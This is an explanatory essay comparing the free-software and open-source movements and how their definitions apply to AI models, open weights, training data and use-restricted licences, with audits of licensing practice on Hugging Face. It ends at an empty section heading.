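# Open Source, Free Software and Open Weights in AI Tools: Does the Label Predict Developer Practice?

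## Free software and open source: two arguments for the same licences

Free software and open-source software are two names for programs that anyone may run, read, change and pass on. Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, and usually translate it into an executable file that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Copyright law lets the author forbid others to copy or alter the code. An author who wants to allow this attaches a licence, which gives everyone written permission under certain conditions.

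Companies and volunteers now publish AI models, coding assistants and agents under these names, most often using the word "open". Someone choosing among these tools may expect a developer who shares code to also take security seriously or leave users' data alone. Whether that expectation is right depends first on what the licences contain. Two groups shaped the licences in the 1980s and 1990s, but disagreed about why anyone should use them.

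### Stallman's argument from power

The free software movement is the older of the two. Richard Stallman, a programmer, started it in 1983, and a year later began work on GNU, an operating system meant to replace the proprietary ones. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program as one whose users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
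- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their modified versions.

The freedoms are numbered from zero because the movement had only three around 1990 and later added the most basic one at the front. Users need the source code to exercise freedoms 1 and 3. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a seller may charge for a copy, but a licence that bars commercial use does not qualify as free.

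The case for these freedoms is a moral one. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Either the users control a program or its developer does.
2. A developer who controls a program also controls part of what its users do, so a nonfree program gives its developer power over them.
3. That power is "unjust in itself", even if the developer never abuses it. Spying and lock-in are further wrongs, which the power tempts developers to commit.
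4. Users have full control only with all four freedoms. Freedoms 0 and 1 give it to each user singly, and freedoms 2 and 3 give it to groups, which matters to the many people who cannot program.

It follows that a nonfree program wrongs its users however well it works. The claim covers only distributed programs, so a developer who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody.

The argument depends most on its third step. A developer might object that choosing a licence is a freedom too. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* answers that freedom means making decisions that mainly affect oneself, whereas choosing a proprietary licence mainly affects other people and is therefore an exercise of power. This is a fair reply to the developer, but a weaker one to a user who knowingly accepts the terms. Stallman holds that such users wrong themselves and sometimes others, as when a person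 who takes calls only on Skype pushes friends into installing it. Readers who think people are entitled to sign away control of their own computing will probably not be persuaded.

### The new name of 1998

In January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. An essay by the programmer Eric Raymond on how volunteers built Linux had influenced the decision. Raymond and a small circle around him saw a chance to win businesses over to free software, and in early February they settled on a new term for it, "open source".

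Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, came up with the term "open source". In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson says she wanted a clearer name because newcomers heard "free" and thought of price. She dates the decisive meeting to February 5, while the Open Source Initiative (2006), the body that grew out of it, dates it to February 3. Readers who commented on Peterson's article found an earlier use of the term in a 1996 announcement, in which the company Caldera described an "open source code model" for its DOS software.

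In *Helping Netscape Make History*, Raymond objected to the term "free software" because it was ambiguous and because it "makes a lot of corporate types nervous". A year later, in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) attributed most of the damage to the second problem, because managers associated the term with communism and hostility to intellectual property. Raymond described the remedy as a marketing campaign. Peterson recalls no political objection to the old name at Foresight's meetings. Both accounts can be true, since Peterson was describing discussions about computer security and Raymond was planning how to sell Linux to large companies.

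The campaigners also foresaw that vendors might misuse the new label. Bruce Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) with Raymond, began registering "open source" as a certification mark, a trademark that others may put on products that meet a standard. Raymond hoped the threat of legal action would scare off abusers. By 2007, he was instead recommending "education and persuasion" in the OSI's *Yes, the ‘open source’ label is still relevant and powerful*.

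### The Open Source Definition and the practical case

Most of the open source definition already existed as guidelines that Perens, who had led Debian, drafted in 1997 for deciding which licences Debian could accept. Debian is a project that assembles a complete Linux system from free software. *The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) describes how these guidelines, with the references to Debian removed, became the new definition, which is a test for licences and not itself a licence.

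The current text, in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), has ten points. A licence must let anyone sell or give away the software without paying a royalty. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would edit. People must be free to modify the software and distribute their versions on the original terms, although the author may require those versions to carry a different name. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, and the rights must pass automatically to everyone who receives a copy. The remaining points close loopholes, such as a licence that applies only while the program is part of one product.

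OSI gives a practical reason for each point. People need to be able to modify code because "independent peer review and rapid evolutionary selection" depend on it. The ban on restricting fields of work keeps commercial users in the community. The GNU Project demands the same thing under freedom 0, but argues that a program should serve its user's purposes, not its developer's. Perens gives the example of a circuit-design program that the University of California released under a licence barring the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, the restriction stayed in every version that others had built on that code.

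Advocates of open source predict that if many people can read the code, they will find its faults, and if they can also change it, some of them will fix those faults. As a result, the software will become more reliable and cheaper, and companies will adopt it for those reasons, without needing to be convinced about freedom.

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that letting users change and share code often makes software better, but denies that it always does. Proprietary developers sometimes write excellent programs. A pure open-source enthusiast who meets one will ask for a copy, while a free software activist will turn it down and support a free replacement. Stallman also expects users who came for convenience to leave when a proprietary program is more convenient. Raymond responds by pointing to adoption. He argues that the name "free software" frightened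 businesses and governments, and that "open source" brought acceptance the community "barely could have dreamed of". Adoption did grow, but it is hard to know how much of the growth the name caused, since Linux was improving quickly at the same time.

The two sides' arguments overlap. In *Open source its about control and maybe about healing*, Raymond grants that the Free Software Foundation, Stallman's organisation, is "not wrong" about freedom, and only advises against mentioning it in front of executives. Raymond also claims control as a benefit, but he means programmers' control over their own work, whereas Stallman means users' control over their computers. Whitinger's *Free Software, Open Source?* quotes Perens's later complaint that the term "open source" had "de-emphasized the importance of the freedoms".

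### Why a licence does not reveal its author's ethic

Despite this disagreement, the two camps accept nearly the same licences. Stallman knows of no released free source code that would fail the open-source definition, and describes the cases of open-source code that is not free as few. One is Open Watcom, a compiler whose licence does not let users modify it and keep the result private. A larger gap arises with devices that contain free code but will not run any version the owner has changed, a practice Stallman calls tivoization after the TiVo video recorder. The source code meets both definitions, but the program on the device is not free software, because freedom 1 has no effect there.

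A developer's choice among the licences that both movements accept is weak evidence of motive. Stallman designed the GNU General Public License (GPL) to protect users' freedom. Linux, the showpiece of the open-source campaign, uses version 2 of the GPL, and Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, endorsed the term "open source" the day after the first meeting. Raymond released *The Revenge of the Hackers*, his essay about re-branding free software, under the GPL, according to the copyright page of O'Reilly's *Open Sources* (1999). Perens also recommends the GPL, largely because it brings improvements back to the author. A developer may therefore choose the GPL out of conviction, to get improvements back, or because the project they are building on already uses it.

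### Permissive and copyleft licences

The GPL is a copyleft licence. Anyone may change a program released under it, but anyone who distributes a changed version must license it under the GPL and supply the source code, so that nobody can take these freedoms away from later users. People who keep their changes private do not have to do either.

A permissive licence lacks this rule, and the MIT License is the usual example. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016), a lawyer's reading of the 171-word licence, identifies the permission "to deal in the Software without restriction" as the core of the grant. In return, anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company can therefore improve an MIT-licensed library and sell the result without sharing the source code of its improvements, which the GPL would not allow. The GNU Project prefers copyleft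 but regards free software without it as ethical too, so the choice between copyleft and permissive licences does not separate the camps either.

Mitchell found even the notice condition "breaking down" in 2016, mainly among web developers, although there were plenty of tools for meeting it. Developers were already departing from the licence on a point it covers.

### What the licences leave out

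The MIT License does not cover security or privacy. Its last paragraph, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, provides the software "as is", without warranty of any kind. Mitchell explains that the commercial code in nearly every US state adds certain promises to a sale of goods unless the seller opts out in writing. One is merchantability, the promise that goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary use. Another is fitness for a particular purpose, which applies when the seller knows that the buyer is relying on the goods for some special task. The MIT text excludes both, together with any promise that the code infringes nobody's rights, and denies liability for damages.

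The GPL's standard notice also disclaims any warranty, as does every other licence that Perens reviews. Perens thinks this is reasonable because authors who give programs away have no income from them to pay for insurance or lawyers, and would stop sharing if users could sue. Careful and careless developers use the same disclaimer, so readers cannot use it to judge how careful a developer is.

The MIT licence does not require developers to test for vulnerabilities or fix known ones, and it does not limit the data a program may send back to them. Free software doctrine does not impose these duties or limits either. According to the GNU Project, a program that arbitrarily rejects valid input, or fails every time, can still be free, because users may remove the code responsible. By the same reasoning, a program that reports on its users can carry a free licence. Privacy statutes and other laws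 still apply, whatever the licence.

The licences give users permission to inspect and repair the software. The GNU Project points out that people without the four freedoms cannot check a program for back doors or find out what personal information it reports. This permission is valuable, but it protects users only if somebody has the skill and time to use it.

### The parts of an AI tool

So far, "program" has meant one body of code under one licence. An AI tool has several parts, often from different owners, and each part can have its own terms of use.

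| Part | What it is | What its terms settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client code | The program on the user's machine, such as a chat window or a coding agent | Who may copy and change that program |
| Libraries | Ready-made code by other authors that the client uses | The same, separately for each library |
| Model weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output | Who may download, run, alter and share the model |
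| Training data | The text, images or code used to train the model | Whether outsiders may obtain and reuse it |
| Hosted service | Servers on which a company runs the model for users | What the operator may do with whatever users send |

A coding assistant may have a client under the MIT License that sends every request to a proprietary model on a company's servers. The client is correctly called open source, but people have long disagreed about whether the label fits a program that depends on proprietary software. In the late 1990s the KDE project wrote a graphical desktop for Linux under the GPL, but the desktop could not run without Qt, a proprietary library. KDE's developers called their programs open source, while Perens and others called them "Open Source fragments of non-Open-Source programs". The dispute ended only when Qt's owner, facing two rival free projects, changed the library's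 licence. The GNU Project similarly holds that if program A automatically launches program B, anyone who distributes A as it stands has to judge both.

Weights and data raise questions that did not come up with KDE. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* cites Llama 2, which Meta called open source though its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Mitchell notes in *Open Source When We Say So* that OSI's later definition of Open Source AI sets separate requirements for the code, the parameters and the information about training data.

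Ordinary software licences have the least effect on hosted services. The GPL requires people to share source code only when they distribute a program, and a company that runs a modified program on its own server is not distributing it. The GNU Affero General Public License, a variant of the GPL, requires the company to offer the modified source code to people who use the program over a network. It does not govern what the company does with the text those users type in. Stallman objects to handing one's computing to such servers, whatever the software's licence.

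## What "open" means when the product is a model

A language model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. To produce the weights, developers gather and filter a large body of text, then run training code that gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can then run the model without the text or the training code.

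A person who gets the source code of a text editor has the same files that its developers work from. But a company that releases a model can give people enough to run and adapt it while withholding most of what was used to make it. The terms "open weights", "Open Source AI" and "free machine-learning application" refer to different amounts of disclosure, and only Open Source AI has a finished definition from an established body.

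### Open weights

A model has open weights if people can download its trained parameters. The term does not imply that the developer has published the training data or training code, and it does not specify a licence. Some open-weight models use the permissive MIT or Apache-2.0 licences, while others come with a list of forbidden uses.

In early 2025, the Open Source Alliance tried to establish a narrower meaning of "open weight" with a draft that followed the Open Source Definition. Its convenor, Sam Johnston, said in a press release, Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, that the draft was for vendors that wanted to call their models open source but could not or would not release the data. Most people still use the term in the looser sense.

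The Open Source Initiative's September 2026 statement, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, describes what people gain from downloadable weights. They can run the model on their own machines and pay only for hardware and electricity, or choose a company to host it. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) while keeping control of those examples. However, they cannot fully investigate why the model gives a certain answer, because they have neither the training code nor any description of the training data.

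The gain in privacy comes from running the model on one's own hardware. Someone who uses the same weights through a hosting company sends every prompt to that company.

### Open Source AI

OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. It carries over the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and then takes up a question from the older definition for software: which form of the work would a person prefer to have in order to change it? For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative requires three things:

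- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The description covers all the data, including any that the developer cannot share: where they came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the public or purchasable parts.
- **Code.** The developer must publish the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under licences that OSI has approved.
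- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights under terms that OSI has approved.

OSI applies the same test whether a developer offers a "system", a "model" or "weights". "Open Source weights" in OSI's sense must therefore come with the code and data information behind them. The phrase is easy to confuse with "open weights", which need not come with either.

OSI wrote "terms" for the weights and "licences" for the code because the legal status of weights is uncertain. Copyright protects human creative work, and it is unclear whether it extends to numbers produced by a training run. If it does not, people don't need a copyright licence to use the weights, and the licence's conditions could bind them only as a contract would. In 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, published a permissive licence for this situation, called OpenMDW. It grants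 rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, and one document can cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation. It does not require developers to release any part they want to withhold.

OSAID has no safety requirements, so a developer can meet the definition without doing any safety testing. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* treats responsible development as "a separate conversation".

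### How OSI arrived at its requirements

The list of requirements grew out of the Model Openness Framework, another Linux Foundation project. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) describes the framework as a three-tier grading system. The lowest tier requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation. The middle tier adds the training and testing code, and the top tier adds the datasets and intermediate versions of the weights.

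In February 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave an early version of the framework's list of components to four volunteer groups, each of which looked at one system. Members voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share that system. Their votes rated training code and weights as "required", but training datasets only as "maybe required". OSI acknowledges that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition without compulsory datasets would still admit Pythia but exclude Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and xAI's Grok. Pythia is a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI, and its dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States.

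The definition sorted those models as OSI had hoped. That is a reasonable check that it matches what people already meant by the term, but it cannot show that users can do without the data. Critics also called the voting undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. OSI had set an October 2024 deadline because its partners feared that European regulators would otherwise write their own definition. The EU's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI, so the meaning of the term has legal consequences.

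Those exemptions help explain why OSI wanted a threshold rather than a scale. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its director at the time, Stefano Maffulli, argued that Linux and BSD have different licences but both count as open source, and that an AI system should similarly either qualify or not. A scale gives researchers more information because it shows which parts are missing, but a threshold is easier to write into a law or a purchasing rule.

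### The Free Software Foundation's unfinished criteria

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) uses the term "machine learning" instead of AI, and judges the whole application, including its software, weights and data. In October 2024 it announced its basic position, quoted by FOSS Force, that no such application is free unless "all its training data and the related scripts" give users the four freedoms.

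The FSF does not appear to have turned this position into a final standard. In February 2025, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, by its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, presented "a work in progress" with no deadline. They were already sure that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. They had not decided whether it is ever morally justifiable to use an application whose training data are unavailable. An FSF post of April 2026 lists what users need to control their computing: the complete training inputs, the configuration settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it.

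The FSF is stricter than OSI mainly on training data. OSI accepts a detailed description of data that the developer cannot share, whereas the FSF requires the data itself, under free terms.

### Are the data the source?

In Johnston's press release, the argument for requiring developers to share training data is that "for AI, the data is the source". On this view, training resembles compiling source code into an executable file, because it turns data into weights that people can run but hardly read. A developer who withholds the data would therefore be withholding the source code.

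OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel's source code, can read it, and can reliably rebuild the same program from it. Nobody programs a model by writing its training data, and even the original developers have trouble producing the same model twice. A contributor to OSI's forum adds, in *Training data access*, that a model's calculations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data. This point is weak, because a compiled program's instructions are exact too, and people still want the source code because it is easier to understand and change.

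The FSF's case for free data does not depend on comparing data to source code. Kooyman and Siewicz state that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code, yet they still conclude that the data should be free. Both organisations could therefore agree that data are not literally source code and would still disagree about what people need to modify and study a model.

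### Modifying and studying a model without its data

People who adapt a model mostly fine-tune it, which requires the weights but not the original data. This is OSI's main reason for leaving datasets out of the "preferred form", and the volunteers' votes also supported that choice.

Fine-tuning cannot make every change, though. Someone who wants a model that has never learned from certain documents has to train a new one without them. OSI itself describes forks in which another developer drops the non-public data and retrains on the rest. Very few people can afford to retrain a large model, but few Linux users can rewrite a kernel either, and the free software movement has never accepted that as a reason to withhold source code. A post on OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, argues that collecting and curating the data seems to be most of the work for many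 models, and that outsiders who cannot see the data have no natural way to contribute to it.

The case for sharing training data is even stronger when people want to study a model. OSI's September 2026 statement cites research on Olmo, a language model from the non-profit research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it. OSI credits this to Olmo being Open Source AI. But the researchers relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OSAID mentions checkpoints only as something a release might include, and it would accept a model whose developer described some of the data without sharing them. The example therefore supports a stricter rule than the one OSI adopted.

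Security raises the same difficulty. An attacker can poison a model by planting harmful examples in its training data, and OSI lists checking for poisoning as a benefit of data information. A good description shows an investigator which websites or collections to suspect, but the investigator needs the documents themselves, in the version the developer used, to find the planted text.

### Data that nobody may lawfully share

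OSI's best argument against requiring developers to publish their training data is legal. Patients may agree to let a developer train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. EU copyright law lets developers copy protected works to analyse them, but not distribute the copies. Data that are lawful to share in one country may be unlawful to share in another. Large datasets also almost inevitably contain some protected material by accident, and if publication were required, a model could lose its open-source status whenever somebody found some.

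OSI therefore sorts training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What the developer must do, according to OSI |
| --- | --- |
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare them | Share them |
| Public: anyone can inspect them while they stay online | Say in full where to find them |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies them, perhaps for a fee | Say in full where to get them |
| Unshareable: personal medical records, for example | Describe them in detail |

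The duty to share open data appears in OSI's FAQ, but the definition itself requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain them. OSI concedes that such a list may be of little use a few years later because web pages disappear.

OSI argues that if every dataset had to be public, Open Source AI would shrink to a "tiny" niche while proprietary developers kept training on everything else. The FSF accepts that some developers have good moral reasons to withhold data, and it also uses medical records as its example. It would still call the resulting application nonfree, but it says people might be excused for using it for something as important as diagnosing disease.

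The FSF separates the question of whether a developer is to blame for withholding data from the question of whether users have the data, while OSI tends to merge the two. A legal obstacle excuses the developer, but users still lack the data. KDE's developers likewise had no power to change Qt's licence, yet critics still refused to call the combination open source. However, a label that excludes nearly every useful model gives developers little reason to try to qualify for it. OSI made a similar point in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, where it warned against burdening the developers who are most open about their sources.

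OSI's rule also depends heavily on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides which data count as unshareable and OSI does not review individual systems. Data information seems enough for people who want to adapt a finished model, but it is not enough for those who want to audit one closely or rebuild it.

### Debian's debate

Debian matters in this dispute because OSI based its software definition on Debian's guidelines. Debian's developers had argued about trained models since at least 2018, which led to an unofficial machine-learning policy. The policy uses the term "ToxicCandy" for a model released under a free licence but without free training data, meaning that it looks appealing but has a hidden problem.

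In early 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had also served in one of OSI's volunteer groups, proposed a general resolution, a binding vote of all Debian developers. Under the resolution, a model without its original training data would not have met Debian's guidelines, even if its licence did, so Debian could not have included it in its main collection of software. According to the proposal, a model might satisfy OSAID 1.0 and still fail this test.

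Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before it went to a vote, and said the project needed more time to think about the question. The episode shows that a strict rule had serious support among the people who maintain Debian, but not how many would have voted for it.

### Llama and the limits on who may use a model

A use-restricted licence raises a separate problem because it limits what people may do with the parts they receive. Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best-known example. Besides the clause on companies with more than 700 million monthly users, it requires users to follow a policy that lists forbidden activities.

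The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* finds that the Llama 3 licences fail freedom 0 and the 1998 software definition's bans on discriminating against users and against fields of work, so OSI could reject them without its new definition. The FSF had already reached the same verdict on Llama 3.1. OSI also complains that newer versions exclude people in the European Union, but that clause, introduced with Llama 3.2, covers only the models that handle images as well as text, and it exempts people who merely use a product built on them.

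The user threshold in the Llama licence protects Meta from its largest competitors, while the list of forbidden activities is meant to prevent harm. Someone could object to the threshold and still support the list.

### Responsible AI Licenses

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid harmful applications of a model, such as certain kinds of surveillance and crime prediction. The project behind them, which has the same name, is meant to help researchers who lose control over how others use a model once they publish it. Those who fear misuse may decide not to publish at all, and a licence with these restrictions would let them share their work with a clearer conscience.

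The OpenRAIL versions allow free access, modification and commercial use, except for the listed purposes. Anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. This requirement resembles the GPL's copyleft, which makes distributors pass on freedoms rather than prohibitions.

The licences spread quickly. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Llama, Google's Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models among those with such restrictions, and notes that a French government centre prefers open models whose licences prohibit unethical use. As variants multiplied, McDuff, Contractor and colleagues (2024) argued that the licences needed standard wording because confusion over differing clauses would make them less effective, but that developers should still be able to adapt the restrictions to fields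 such as medicine.

The FSF condemned these licences in April 2026. A summary of its post, which wxie (2026), in *RAIL*, reproduces, declares any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". The longer extracts in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* add several arguments:

1. RAIL does not require developers to release the training inputs, settings and code that users need to control their computing. A developer can adopt it and keep power over users.
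2. The moral language of the licence therefore helps to market models that may themselves be unethical.
3. A restriction can also stop people from using a program for the common good.
4. There are better remedies for injustice, such as public support for free tools and strong copyleft licences.

The first argument is correct, but it applies equally to the MIT License, which doesn't require anyone to release training data. It is a fair complaint about marketing but does little to show that use restrictions are wrong. The FSF's case against those restrictions relies on freedom 0, which people who favour them have already decided to limit. Some Slashdot readers objected that the GPL restricts people too. The usual reply is that the GPL's conditions apply to distributing a program, not to running it.

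A practical objection may carry more weight with people who do not share the FSF's principles. A licence is unlikely to deter somebody who plans a fraud, and to enforce it a developer would have to discover the misuse and go to court. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found gaps in the wording of one RAIL licence and wondered how far its drafters meant to pursue offenders rather than express concern. Companies with legal departments probably take such clauses seriously. Even *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, which is sympathetic to the licences, calls for more research on whether they work, so their effect on misuse remains largely unknown.

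Like ordinary software licences, RAIL does not cover what a developer does with the prompts that users send to its servers.

### Five releases

All five models in this table have open weights. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. BigScience, an international research project, built BLOOM and wrote one of the first RAIL licences for it.

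| Release | Licence on the weights | Training code and data | Open Source AI under OSAID 1.0? | Free under the FSF's published position? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Llama licence, use-restricted | Full code and data withheld | No | No |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | Apache-2.0 | Full code and data withheld | No | No |
| Olmo (Ai2) | Apache-2.0 | Both available | Yes | Doubtful |
| Apertus | Apache-2.0 | Code, plus scripts to rebuild the data from public sources | Probably | Doubtful |
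| BLOOM (BigScience) | RAIL, use-restricted | Code available, data partly available | No, but probably yes under another licence | No |

The OSI verdicts on Mixtral, Olmo and BLOOM come from its 2024 trial, and the other entries apply the definitions to what the developers have published. OSI stresses that the trial results are not certificates. Volunteers set out to review 13 systems, but most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. For that reason, OSI decided to keep approving licences and leave others to check individual systems. A developer's claim to meet the definition may therefore not have been independently checked.

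Mixtral fails the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) because Mistral discloses little about how it made the model, although it allows people to use it for anything. BLOOM fails because its licence forbids certain uses, even though BigScience discloses a great deal about how it was made. A company that wants to build a product without legal worries would prefer Mixtral, while an auditor would learn more from BLOOM.

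It is doubtful whether Olmo and Apertus meet the FSF's standard, because their developers trained them largely on text from the web. Publishing a dataset, or the means to rebuild it, does not give users permission to change and redistribute every page in it. A model would have a better chance of meeting the standard if its developer used only works in the public domain or under free licences. EleutherAI's Common Pile is such a dataset, so the standard is possible to meet, though demanding.

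The entries describe particular releases, and a developer may change its terms from one to the next. DeepSeek put use restrictions on several early models, then released its R1 model under the MIT License in January 2025.

### OSI's review of the definition

OSI has always presented version 1.0 as a starting point, and critics fault it for opposite reasons. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that Perens and Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source body OpenUK, were still unconvinced a year after its release. The main complaints were that it does not require open data and that applying "open source" to AI at all might make the term meaningless. Other critics find the definition too restrictive because no major commercial model met it, as OSI policy analyst Jordan Maris said at a conference covered by the Joomla Community Magazine.

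By October 2025, people involved in the review were preparing recommendations to the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for "an updated version" of the Open Source AI Definition, according to the programme for a conference talk, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). A year later OSI was still gathering opinions. In *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), it announced small meetings in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October, where people from industry, government, universities and civil society could discuss the definition's future. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. On 10 November OSI described the salons as the start of a series. At the end of that month, its website still presented the 2024 text as the current definition (*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*).

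## How AI projects use the label

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish models and training datasets. Anyone can upload a model there and call it open, and neither OSI nor the FSF checks such claims. Several researchers have therefore compared what developers call their models with the licences, files and data they provide.

### Licences on "open" models

Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University graduate student working with the Open Source Initiative (OSI), searched Hugging Face for models with "open" in their name or description and found 20,069. Nearly 60% had no licence, according to Toscano's talk in OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025). Another 23% used Apache-2.0 and about 5% used the MIT License, according to the project page Toscano wrote with OSI. If copyright covers the weights of an unlicensed model, only the owner may copy or change them, even if the owner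 describes the model as open.

Toscano acknowledged that the search was noisy. A description that only mentions an open dataset would probably match. Missing licences are also common among models that nobody calls open. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of the site's roughly 2.9 million models by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that almost 70% had no licence. The two counts differ in date and method, but nothing in them suggests that people who call their models open are more careless about licences than other uploaders.

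RedMonk found that more than two thirds of the models that had a licence used one approved by OSI. Some of these licences are invalid. For example, some developers have put Apache-2.0 on models they trained using Llama, although Meta's terms do not let them grant such broad rights.

Both counts give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. Yet about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). The licences that large developers choose therefore affect far more people. Toscano examined large developers' licences separately and found that most companies used both standard and custom ones. Google had put 638 of its 1,050 models under Apache-2.0 and 329 under its own Gemma licence, which restricts use. Meta had labelled none of its 70 models as Apache-2.0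 or MIT. In general, companies put their largest models under custom licences and released smaller or older ones under standard terms.

The popular models of 2026 look somewhat better on this measure. OSI reports that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey had an OSI-approved licence, but adds that this does not make them Open Source AI.

### What popular releases leave out

The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also examines what developers publish alongside the weights. It compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none included the "data recipe" that OSI asks for in OSAID 1.0. Beneath the comparison, Mozilla instead prints the ten points of OSI's software definition, which do not mention training data.

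The result covers only well-known models. In its own introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists other projects that publish all three, including Pythia, Olmo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that such projects usually attract less attention and use than large companies' models. Someone who picks a popular "open" model is therefore likely to get the weights without a full account of the training data.

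### The permissive-washing audit

Developers who choose a standard licence may still leave out the documents that go with it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for those documents in datasets, in models trained on those datasets, and in GitHub applications that use those models.

They built their chains from dataset to model to application as follows:

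1. They started with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and kept those that at least one user had "liked". They then added the earlier models on which these were based, which brought the total to 152,246.
2. They kept the models whose developers had listed a training dataset, either for the model itself or for an earlier one it was based on. This left 39,942 models, linked to 10,193 datasets.
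3. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned these models by their full names, and analysed the code to confirm that each program really loaded the model. They dropped programs that no user had starred.
4. They discarded incomplete chains. The remaining 124,278 chains contained 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, many of which appeared in more than one chain.

To test licence compliance, the team used only the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). They checked the files with ScanCode, a program that recognises licences and copyright notices. An item was fully compliant if its files contained a copyright notice naming the rights holder and licence text that matched the standard wording by at least 90%.

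| Item | Number checked | Licence text present | Copyright notice present | Both present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

They then looked further along the chains for the copyright notices of the few datasets and models that had passed. Only 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (about 28%) preserved the dataset's notice, and 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. Applications did better in the rare cases where both the dataset and the model had complete documents, with 12 of 27 keeping both notices.

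Jewitt and colleagues call applying a permissive label without these documents "permissive washing". They warn that someone who relies on such a label may be reusing the work outside the terms of its licence and could be sued.

The audit is strong evidence that the documents are missing. The team checked its method against full scans of a sample of projects and found that the method had missed every licence in only about 2% of the models and 1% of the datasets, so search errors cannot explain a gap of more than 90%. However, only 7.1% of all models on Hugging Face list their training data, and the audit provides no evidence about the rest.

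It is less clear how many developers broke a licence. The MIT License's conditions apply to people who redistribute someone else's work, so a developer that uploads its own model without the licence text does not violate them. The label is still some evidence that the developer meant to grant the rights in the licence. The omission mainly causes problems for developers who later redistribute the model, because they have no notice to copy.

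The 5.75% figure needs even more caution. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the GitHub project may not contain a copy of the model, and its developer may then have no duty to include the model's notice. The figure is more useful as a measure of how rarely developers formally credit the models they use. It misses informal credit because the researchers searched for the exact wording of the notice.

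### Why the files are missing

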